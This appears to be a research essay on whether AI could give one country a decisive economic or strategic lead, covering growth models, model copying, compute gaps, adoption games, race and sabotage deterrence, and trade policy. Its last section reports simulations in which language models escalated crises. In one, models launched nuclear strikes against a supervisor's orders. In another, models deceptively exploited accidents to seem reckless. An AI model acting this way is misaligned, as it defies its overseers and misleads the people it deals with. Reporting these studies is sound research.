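Y is the size of the economy, t is time in years, and dY/dt is how much the economy adds per year. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, 0.05Y, so an economy of size 1 grows at 5% a year and an economy of size 10 at 50%. An economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches this size after t years:

Y = Y₀ ÷ (1 − 0.05 × Y₀ × t)

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower | Same ratio if both grew at 5% |
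|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 2 |
| 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 21 | 2 |

In year 20 the leader's economy becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe growth until something runs out.

The follower reaches size 1 in year 20 and would then repeat the leader's path, 20 years late. This constant delay would leave it further and further behind in size. A rival only seven months behind, roughly how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, would do much better. Its economy would be at 7.7 when the leader's reached 10, and would fall below half the leader's size only in the last seven months before year 20. A short lead therefore gives a large advantage only if growth becomes extremely fast. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it, and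 that output might eventually double in weeks.

### Trade and the need for partners

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a single economy, which puts a leading country that doesn't trade with them at a disadvantage. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, they would form a bloc three times its size. If the whole world starts at size 1 and each side follows the equation above, the bloc would be nine times as large as the United States after 20 years.

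To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson finds it plausible that a country with a lead in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American to foreign output, since a 25% share cannot itself grow eightfold. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which makes the American share 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

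However, no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about printing chips. Davidson replies that everyone else would suffer too. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If its output doubled every year, it would regain what it had lost in about 19 months. It could also threaten a break to get a favourable trade deal, or withdraw from trade gradually.

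This assumes that the break hurts both sides equally, but the models of economic leverage suggest that this is rare. Partners can also refuse bad terms. ASML could turn down an American AI company that demanded most of the profit from an improved machine, wait six months, and work with whichever company was second. The leader might be able to buy ASML's suppliers or lure away its engineers, but that would also take time, and the second company would be catching up.

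A bloc that outgrows the rest could also split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer to leave nobody behind. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away.

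### Copying the leader

Davidson considers diffusion the most serious objection. Followers can copy the discoveries a leader has to make, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. He points out that when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a single published graph made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any AI system they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

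Ordinary business would spread the technology even without spies. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to German manufacturers, who would use it to build advanced robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. The US government could forbid such sales, but this would make the country poorer in the short run, and the customers might buy from Chinese companies instead.

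Davidson can imagine two groups making the necessary effort. One is a small clique that has seized power in the leading country and runs it with obedient AI systems. The other, which he thinks more likely, is a group of allies that extends today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The AI company Anthropic has called for something close to this, with tighter export controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial as well as a political reason to want this.

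Copying might also be too slow to help. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast while foreign engineers took its products apart at the usual human pace, a rival six months behind would be behind by the equivalent of 50 years of research at the old pace. Anything it copied would be obsolete before it could be manufactured. Spying might get harder too, since few people would know the secrets once AI did the research. This argument is strongest if the rival has no comparable AI. A rival with slightly older AI would speed up its copying as well, and it would have a finished product to work from. It might not even have to use its own AI if two companies in the leading country were competing to sell it theirs.

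Davidson's second argument is that a country could outgrow the rest by claiming resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the energy of the solar system would have a far larger economy than any confined to one planet. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of these resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything. Claiming resources in space might therefore make an existing lead permanent without creating one.

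### How long a lead has to be

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead of months could be enough for such an advantage even if AI improved gradually. He claimed that several times in the last three centuries, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was during the industrial revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead would have given then.

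A leader also does not have to invent more than everyone else combined. It can use every idea that others publish while keeping its own secret, so it always has the most ideas. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would leak less than a whole economy. He pointed to the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union built four years after the United States, despite having spies inside the American project.

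In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 a year, so the rival is a year behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast for everyone, the rival finds those 100 ideas in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

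Kokotajlo compares two growing economies to cars speeding up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. If each car relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. Davidson's growth equation describes the first situation, since each economy's growth depends only on its own size. The more progress comes from shared ideas, the more the real world resembles the second.

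Kokotajlo still believes that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. It is an open question whether the actual lead shrinks more quickly than the lead required. Kokotajlo had set out to challenge the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast of gradual progress. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

### Invention and adoption

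The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that economic power has shifted towards countries that spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, whoever invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry and American science was not especially strong. But the United States trained many ordinary engineers and used machine tools in one industry after another, and it became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes its failure to do so to the wider use of computers across American industry.

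If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead in models matters little compared with the decades companies need to learn how to use them. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a late-2025 survey of more than 5,000 European firms, in which only 7% used AI significantly. The most common obstacle was a lack of skills.

AGI could spread faster than earlier technologies because it might supply the skilled engineers whose scarcity slowed them. But it would still need customers, permits and machines, and owners of existing factories would have to agree to change them. Ding's history is the best available evidence on how technology changes the balance of power, but none of his cases involved a technology that could help install itself.

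Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, is more worried. Its *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models let Chinese manufacturers use AI widely, which produces factory data they can use to improve it, and that controls on advanced chips do little to stop this. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that China has much of a data advantage, because Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another and the most advanced models increasingly depend on specialised training material that Chinese labs still have to buy. But Qian is writing about who builds the best general models, and a factory's own data could make it more productive even if the data doesn't improve those models.

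A government's policy depends on which of these views it accepts. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) reduce the disagreement to three questions with two answers each, which gives eight possible worlds. The first is whether AI will speed up towards superintelligence or remain very good at some things and poor at others. The second is whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and the third is whether China is racing for the most advanced AI or plans to imitate it later. Davidson's scenario depends on fast progress that is hard to copy, while Ding's history is the better guide if progress is slower and easy to copy. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to decide which world is most likely, but to test their policies against the more dangerous ones.

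### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that rivals can easily copy advances in AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been only 4 months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026.

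Other estimates are less favourable. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged in April that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It also reported that the gap was widening, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind at hacking in October. The Nightly reported that British government researchers found a lag of four to seven months for a Chinese model released in June, down from six to ten months the year before.

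Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost half, which would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months. The comparisons also cover only released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap much lower, at 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). That percentage is misleading because it compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on a scale that works like chess ratings, where only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A difference of 39 points implies that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

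### The gap in computing

China is much further behind in computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The Chinese site has plenty of electricity, but Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Chinese chips with the same amount. A Chinese data centre that used as much electricity as an American one would therefore have 40% of its computing power.

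Huawei will not close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of the necessary memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing out of each unit. Together, these differences would limit Huawei's output to about 1% of Nvidia's. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, argues that this advantage in computing power will decide the contest in America's favour.

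So far, however, the United States' large advantage in computing power has given it only a small lead in AI models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China for training AI and that its models are 6.5 months ahead. The institute calculated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of 13 months. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a better one. China rejects the accusation that its labs do this illicitly. If the institute is right, stopping distillation would roughly double the American lead. According to CNAS (2026), the US government has started trying to stop the practice, after a memorandum in April 2026 accused foreign groups of copying American models on an industrial scale.

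Chinese labs also rent chips abroad. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that they can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, about 1 million of them in foreign data centres. The institute expected the number abroad to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and urged American policymakers to tighten limits on this access. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese labs are under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and that their models may fall up to nine months behind.

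American policy is not consistently strict, though. Since January 2026 Washington has considered applications to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of them would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The effort that Davidson thinks a leader would need has begun, but it conflicts with American companies' wish to sell chips to China.

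### Measuring a country's capacity

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of how much AI a government could use in a dispute, which a count of chips does not show. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing output from AI models of a given quality. Quality matters because a million pages from a weak model may be worth less than one page from a strong one. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use the country's computers for a national purpose until they are ready.

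Suppose country A can produce 100 units of AI output a day, but private companies control nearly all of its computers. Its government gets only 5 of those units a day until it can redirect the rest, which takes 60 days. Country B can produce only 20 units a day, but its government starts with 1 and gets all 20 after five days. By day 60, A's government has used a total of 300 units and B's has used 1,105. A's government then catches up in about ten days. B therefore has the advantage in a dispute that lasts a month, but A has it if the dispute lasts a year.

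A government in a crisis could not build new data centres in time to help. According to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a new one usually takes 12 to 18 months near the Chinese city of Ulanqab and 18 to 24 months in the United States. The government would have to take computers away from other users, and it would need to know where those computers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power unless data centres have to identify their customers.

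Mobilisation probably matters less for planning than for other uses of AI, such as weapons research or hacking. Any trade ministry could afford the computing power behind the program that won the Metaculus Cup. If a planner must check ten options at every move, sixteen times as much computing power lets it look only 1.2 moves further ahead.

### Copying the planner

The AI models that a planner uses are easier to obtain than the hardware that runs them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared how concentrated the two markets are by adding up the squares of each supplier's percentage share, a method Hirschman introduced in 1945. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500.

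| Part of the AI supply chain | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

A ministry that loses access to one model can usually find another, but a chipmaker has no replacement for ASML. The index slightly understates the risk of losing access to models because it counts companies rather than countries, and a single export ban might apply to several American suppliers.

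An open-weight model avoids even that risk. A ministry can run it on its own computers, where no foreign company can switch it off or read the questions. The ministry's planner would be a few months behind the best. The magnet trap described earlier could take years to close country A's factory. Long before then, A could download a model as good as the one country B had used to design the trap, and ask it whether to keep the factory open. A lead of a few months would be more useful for moves that are quick and hard to undo. This argument assumes that a model's skill at planning improves with its general test scores, which researchers have yet to show for economic strategy.

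Secret data spread much less easily than models. A rival that downloads the same model does not get the government's confidential records or the planner's own notes on earlier negotiations, which helped TACTIC. But the country with the best AI does not necessarily have the best data. For example, China knows more about its own magnet makers than the United States does, whichever country has the better model.

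AI might weaken this protection as well. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could infer secrets from non-secret information, and suggest that in an extreme case it might roughly reconstruct what ministers said in a closed meeting from what is known about how they behave. They leave open how far this could go. If AI became good at such inference, a lead in models would be a bigger advantage than it is now, because a state could use its better model to estimate which of its rival's companies were running out of stock without seeing their records.

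## Why rivals adopt the same tools

A rival that can copy an AI planner within months also needs a reason to do so. Fear may be enough, even if the first state built its planner only to protect itself.

### One tool for defence and attack

A trade ministry that wants to protect its car industry has to find out which parts come from a single supplier, how long stocks would last and how quickly factories could switch to alternatives. It needs the same information about a rival's car industry if it wants to threaten it. One calculation can often provide both sets of answers. For example, each run of Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulation of a break in trade between two countries gave the losses on both sides.

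A government's use of the answers can be just as ambiguous. If country A stockpiles two years' worth of magnets, country B can no longer threaten to cut off its supply, so A is also freer to put pressure on B. A government preparing to attack B's economy might well start by buying the same magnets.

Rivals may adopt the same tools because of what political scientists call a security dilemma. Steps that make one state safer make another feel less safe, and the second state responds in a way that alarms the first. In a classic 1978 account, Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worse when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Outsiders mostly can't tell with AI planners, because a foreign spy could read a planner's entire source code and still not know what officials were asking it.

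### A game of adoption

Suppose two states each choose either to build a planner that searches for the other's weak points or to hold back. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A builds** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

As in the tariff game, each state is better off building whether or not the other does. Both therefore build and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

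Now suppose that a state gets only 4 for being the only one with a planner, perhaps because foreign customers hear about it and start buying elsewhere. Each state now prefers to hold back if it is sure its rival will, but still prefers to build if it expects its rival to build. This is a coordination game, in which the states only have to reassure each other that they will hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

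In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, would be a coordination game they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This threshold is low because they expect even the winner of such a race to face war, loss of control over its AI or the end of its democracy. An AI that plans tariffs and export controls carries no comparable danger, so a state would need more trust in its rival to do without one.

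A state also has to guess what its rival stands to gain. If A would gain only 4 from building alone but believes B would gain 8, A will expect B to build and will build as well.

A planner might also be worth having whatever the rival does, in which case both states would adopt one. If they used planners mainly to repair their own weak points, each might get a payoff of 7 when both build them, compared with 6 when neither does. Since good forecasts are cheap to produce and rivals can copy models quickly, the gain from being the only state with a planner is probably small and brief, which makes the prisoner's dilemma less likely. But nobody has measured these payoffs, and a frightened government will act on its own estimates.

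Even in a prisoner's dilemma, states can keep to an agreement if they can detect cheating. Suppose a government always looks ten years ahead and the numbers in the table are yearly payoffs. Keeping the agreement is worth 60 over the ten years. Cheating is worth 8 a year until the rival finds out and builds its own planner, and 3 a year after that. Cheating is worth more only if the government can hide it for more than six years.

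### Trading caution for speed

Governments that decide to build may also hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus caution wins. The winner's caution is the chance that its AI works safely, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

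Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, each of the n teams chooses

caution = μ ÷ (e × n)

or full caution if the result is above 1. A team that becomes slightly less cautious is slightly more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it hates to lose. It pays for this with extra risk only if it wins, and with many teams it probably won't. More teams and more enmity therefore both make teams less cautious.

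Disaster becomes more likely when teams know their own or each other's ability. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that can see a strong rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. If all teams know each other's ability, the winner's caution equals its lead in ability divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster. The researchers' formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

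| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's ability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can sometimes lower the chance of disaster. When ability matters much more than caution and each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When ability and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than to know only their own.

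Some of this applies to governments that use AI for planning. A ministry can get plans sooner by skipping tests against past disputes or cutting the legal review. It can also save time by letting the AI act without approval, which would leave competing AI planners to respond to one another directly. A ministry will be more tempted to take these shortcuts if it thinks a hostile rival is taking them.

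But trade policy, unlike the race to build AI, has no finishing line, so a state whose planner is ready six months late can still use it. A government can also try its planner on small, easily reversed measures and become more careful after a mistake, whereas the teams in the model choose their level of caution only once. A reckless winner in the model endangers everybody, but a bad economic plan mostly hurts the country that follows it, unless the plan starts a trade war. A government may therefore be content to let a reckless rival make mistakes.

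The result about knowledge is the hardest to apply. Teams in the model never panic out of ignorance, because they know the range of possible abilities even when they don't know which team has which ability. American officials in 1962, by contrast, knew little about Soviet cybernetics and feared the worst.

### When the weaker side might strike first

A state that cannot keep up might try to stop its rival instead. Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal, and the follower can attack the leader's AI or wait. The follower loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI improves gradually, but the reverse may be true if AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage.

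Suppose an attack works 60% of the time and the follower always loses 20 to retaliation. If gradual progress by the leader would leave the follower 10 worse off, the follower loses 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 24 on average by attacking and only 10 by waiting. If a sudden breakthrough would leave it 60 worse off, it loses 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 on average by attacking and 60 by waiting. A follower that believes it will have time to respond is less likely to attack, so uncertainty about the pace of AI is itself dangerous.

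Pruet and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which "spiky" AI is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as hacking. They give planning as an example of an ability that could improve suddenly, because a state that looks just far enough ahead can start to set traps its rival cannot see. The research on games and faulty simulations gives reason to doubt that economic planners will improve this abruptly. If they improve gradually, rivals have little reason to attack them.

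In an economic contest, striking first could also mean using leverage before it disappears. Pruet and colleagues mention that researchers are already using AI to look for alternatives to rare earths. If China expected them to succeed within two years, a threat to withhold magnets would be more effective now than later, and China might use it sooner. China would only need to believe that its leverage was running out, even if there were no sudden breakthrough. Nobody has shown that this reasoning influenced China's export controls of 2025.

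### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace by deterring any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. Rivals would sabotage such a project, for instance by secretly corrupting the training of its models or bombing its data centres, because it would endanger them whether the state succeeded or lost control of its AI. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and says it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

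A few months earlier, Katzke and Futerman drew a more alarming conclusion from much the same premise. They argue that if superintelligence would let its owner disarm a nuclear power, other nuclear powers have good reason to attack before anyone finishes building it, and may gamble that a limited attack will not lead to nuclear war. A state could race safely only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or expected to win themselves. Better security would not solve the problem, because rivals that could no longer keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

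Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high. They say the arrangement is stable only while states can see and disrupt one another's projects. Today they probably can, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, but this could change. Security would also have to keep out terrorists while remaining weak enough for foreign governments to get through. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, so they are not neutral about the alternatives, but their objection does not depend on sharing that goal.

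It applies more strongly to AI planners. A trade ministry can run one using a model that anyone can download, on rented computers or a few of its own. A rival would struggle to find those computers, and if it destroyed them, the ministry could install the same model elsewhere the next day. Sabotage is therefore a poor way to stop a trade ministry from planning with AI, even if it might deter a state from building superintelligence.

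### Protection that leaves everyone worse off

Most states will respond to economic threats less dramatically, by depending less on one another. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines what happens when many countries do this at once. Its main example is payment systems, which become more useful to each bank as more banks join.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gets a benefit of 100 from a global payment system that the United States controls, and would get 70 from a home system that all its own banks used. While the banks use the global system, the home system declines until it is worth 50. The United States can then demand up to 50 for continued access, which leaves the country with 50. A government that expects this bans the global system beforehand and keeps 70. If every government does the same, each gets 70 instead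 of the 100 it would have had without the threat, and the United States can no longer use the system to threaten any of them.

In the simplest version of the theory, countries separate completely from the dominant state. In the general version, they still pull away, but not necessarily completely. Each departure makes the global system less useful to the countries that remain, which encourages them to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

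The dominant state can gain by limiting its own demands. If the United States could credibly promise never to ask for more than 10, each country would keep 90 and stay, and the United States would collect 10 from each instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations can make such promises believable. They also think Trump and Xi have used economic threats on a much larger scale than earlier leaders, which helps explain why other countries are now protecting themselves.

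Protection can cost less than this, because a supplier's power over a buyer falls quickly once the buyer has even a small alternative. Under a standard formula for how buyers substitute between suppliers, with an elasticity of substitution of 5, losing the supplier of 95% of an input raises a country's cost for that input by 111%. The increase is 61% if the supplier's share is 85%, and 41% if it is 75%. The first ten-point cut in the supplier's share therefore protects the country much more than the second.

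Clayton and colleagues estimate that Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufacturing, while American power depends heavily on financial services. The United States and its allies supply more than 80% or 90% of many countries' imported financial services. The estimates suggest that countries could become much safer by diversifying a few inputs of this kind, without breaking up the world economy.

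An AI planner could help a government find those inputs and so protect itself with less damage to trade. But a rival's planner might discover weak points that nobody had noticed, and a government that fears this may protect far more industries than it needs to. We cannot tell from the theory which effect would be larger. It does not include AI, and it has only one state that makes threats, so it does not cover two large rivals that threaten each other.

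### Import certificates

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) proposes a way for countries to protect themselves while giving up less trade. It builds on the investor Warren Buffett's 2003 plan for balancing American imports and exports.

Take a country that uses 100 units of strategic goods a year and wants to make at least 80 itself. For every unit that a company exports, it receives one certificate. Importers have to hand in one certificate for every unit they bring in, and they can buy certificates from exporters. The government auctions 20 more. Imports can then exceed exports by at most 20, so

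production = 100 − imports + exports ≥ 80

Suppose a rival secretly subsidises its factories. Under an agreement that fixes only tariffs and subsidies, its cheap goods would push the country's own production below 80. With certificates, importers compete for a limited number, and the price of a certificate rises until imports are back within the limit. The government does not have to anticipate the subsidy or discover it. Certificates would therefore be useful against a rival whose planner had searched a trade agreement for loopholes.

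Kranz compares the certificates with uncoordinated tariffs and subsidies in a model of two countries that both care strongly about producing at home. The importing country reaches its target either way, but the two countries trade all of the products with certificates and at most half of them without coordination.

Governments can also count imports from a reliable ally more favourably than imports from a rival. To work out how much security a country needs, Kranz assumes that a rival who starts a trade crisis can extract a concession worth half the difference between the two sides' losses. If the country would lose 10 and the rival 4, the concession is worth 3. The country is therefore safe once its loss is no larger than the rival's. It can set a lower security target if its citizens would put up with shortages rather than give in.

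The guarantee fails if customs officials do not measure trade correctly. Kranz also expects the certificates to conflict with current World Trade Organization rules, because a panel ruled against India in 2002 for tying carmakers' imports to their exports. The organisation would probably have to change its rules before countries could use them.

The certificates also do not work well for a single small industry such as rare earths. A large domestic producer could hold back exports to make certificates scarce, which would raise their price and keep out foreign competitors. Kranz therefore recommends one broad target for many goods. But a surplus of steel can then make up for a shortage of magnets, so a country could meet its target and still have a dangerous chokepoint. Giving magnets more weight would help but would not guarantee a minimum supply.

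Kranz developed the proposal partly with very advanced AI in mind. If AI changed production costs faster than diplomats could renegotiate tariffs, the certificate price would adjust without negotiation.

### What an agreement could check

States could also try to limit the planners themselves. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. This is easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and the technology is not used throughout the economy. General-purpose AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman make an exception for superintelligence projects, because these would probably need enormous data centres that other states could see.

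Planners are among the hardest AI systems to inspect. They don't need a special data centre, and they may use the same models and records as the rest of a ministry. To prove that it used its planner only for defence, a government would have to show inspectors its queries and the results, including a list of its own weakest points, which an attacker would want.

Another drawback of inspections, if the race model is right, is that revealing how good each side's planner is might encourage both sides to cut corners. It would be safer for inspectors to report only whether a state had kept to the rules.

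Governments can check each other's actions more easily than each other's planning. Two states could agree, for example, to give 60 days' notice before any new export control. Each would notice a violation as soon as customs officers stopped a shipment. The notice would also make fast planning less valuable, because the target would have time to stockpile goods or negotiate. The truce between the United States and China already relies on public measures with fixed dates, which both governments can check.

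A rule that officials must approve every move would be much harder to enforce, because a signature doesn't show whether the official studied the plan or signed whatever the planner proposed. Notice periods also have a gap, since they cover only announced measures. A state could still quietly buy up the output of a foreign mine.

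## What happens when AI planners act against one another

If rivals can copy a planner within months, much of its advantage may disappear. A state that answers a tariff within an hour gains nothing over an equally fast rival, but both have less time to notice a mistake. In a review of the 2026 essay collection *Geopolitics of AI*, Alnajar reports that contributor Mark Leonard expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase any first-mover advantage. Some differences would remain, because each government would still have its own secret data and chokepoints.

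In *AI as Strategist*, another essay in the collection, Michael Mazarr (2026) imagines states that follow the advice of AI models, which compete mostly with other states' models. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategy scenarios, had them react to one another's moves, and then discussed the lessons with them. Based on these trials, he expects AI agents to trade dozens of moves a day as they probe for advantages. He thinks even models that can identify the risks of escalation could get caught in escalating moves and countermoves, and leaders might be afraid to take back control because everything would be happening at machine speed.

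Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, since he tried only a few models and scenarios. He also doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategy completely. But he points to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people let a model do their thinking because thinking is tiring and the answer is uncertain.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have run more controlled experiments, mostly about war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two early ones. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that every model they tested escalated at first, and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common. A year later, Xu and colleagues got similar results with 12 newer models, and saw models launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. All of these models are now well out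 of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, forecast each other's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose from 30 actions described in words, and their choice did not have to match what they had announced. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for returning to the starting position, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

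No model ever made even a minimal concession. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines made a large difference. In open-ended scenarios, GPT-5.2 mostly held back and lost all four of its games against the other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, the result matters for trade disputes because truces and threatened tariffs usually have deadlines.

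The software also caused accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, and some models tried to take advantage of theirs by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking alone, peace, a mutual attack, and being the only one to hold back. Four models played 320 games, 80 in each version.

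| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game lasts | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| The same, with three players and no messages | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

If both players know the game ends after ten rounds, both should attack in the tenth, because the other player will have no chance to retaliate. That leaves no reason to hold back in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

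Nearly all the wars in the first two versions began in the first round, before either player had read a message from the other. So the models must have become more peaceful mainly because they knew they would be able to exchange messages, rather than because of what the messages said.

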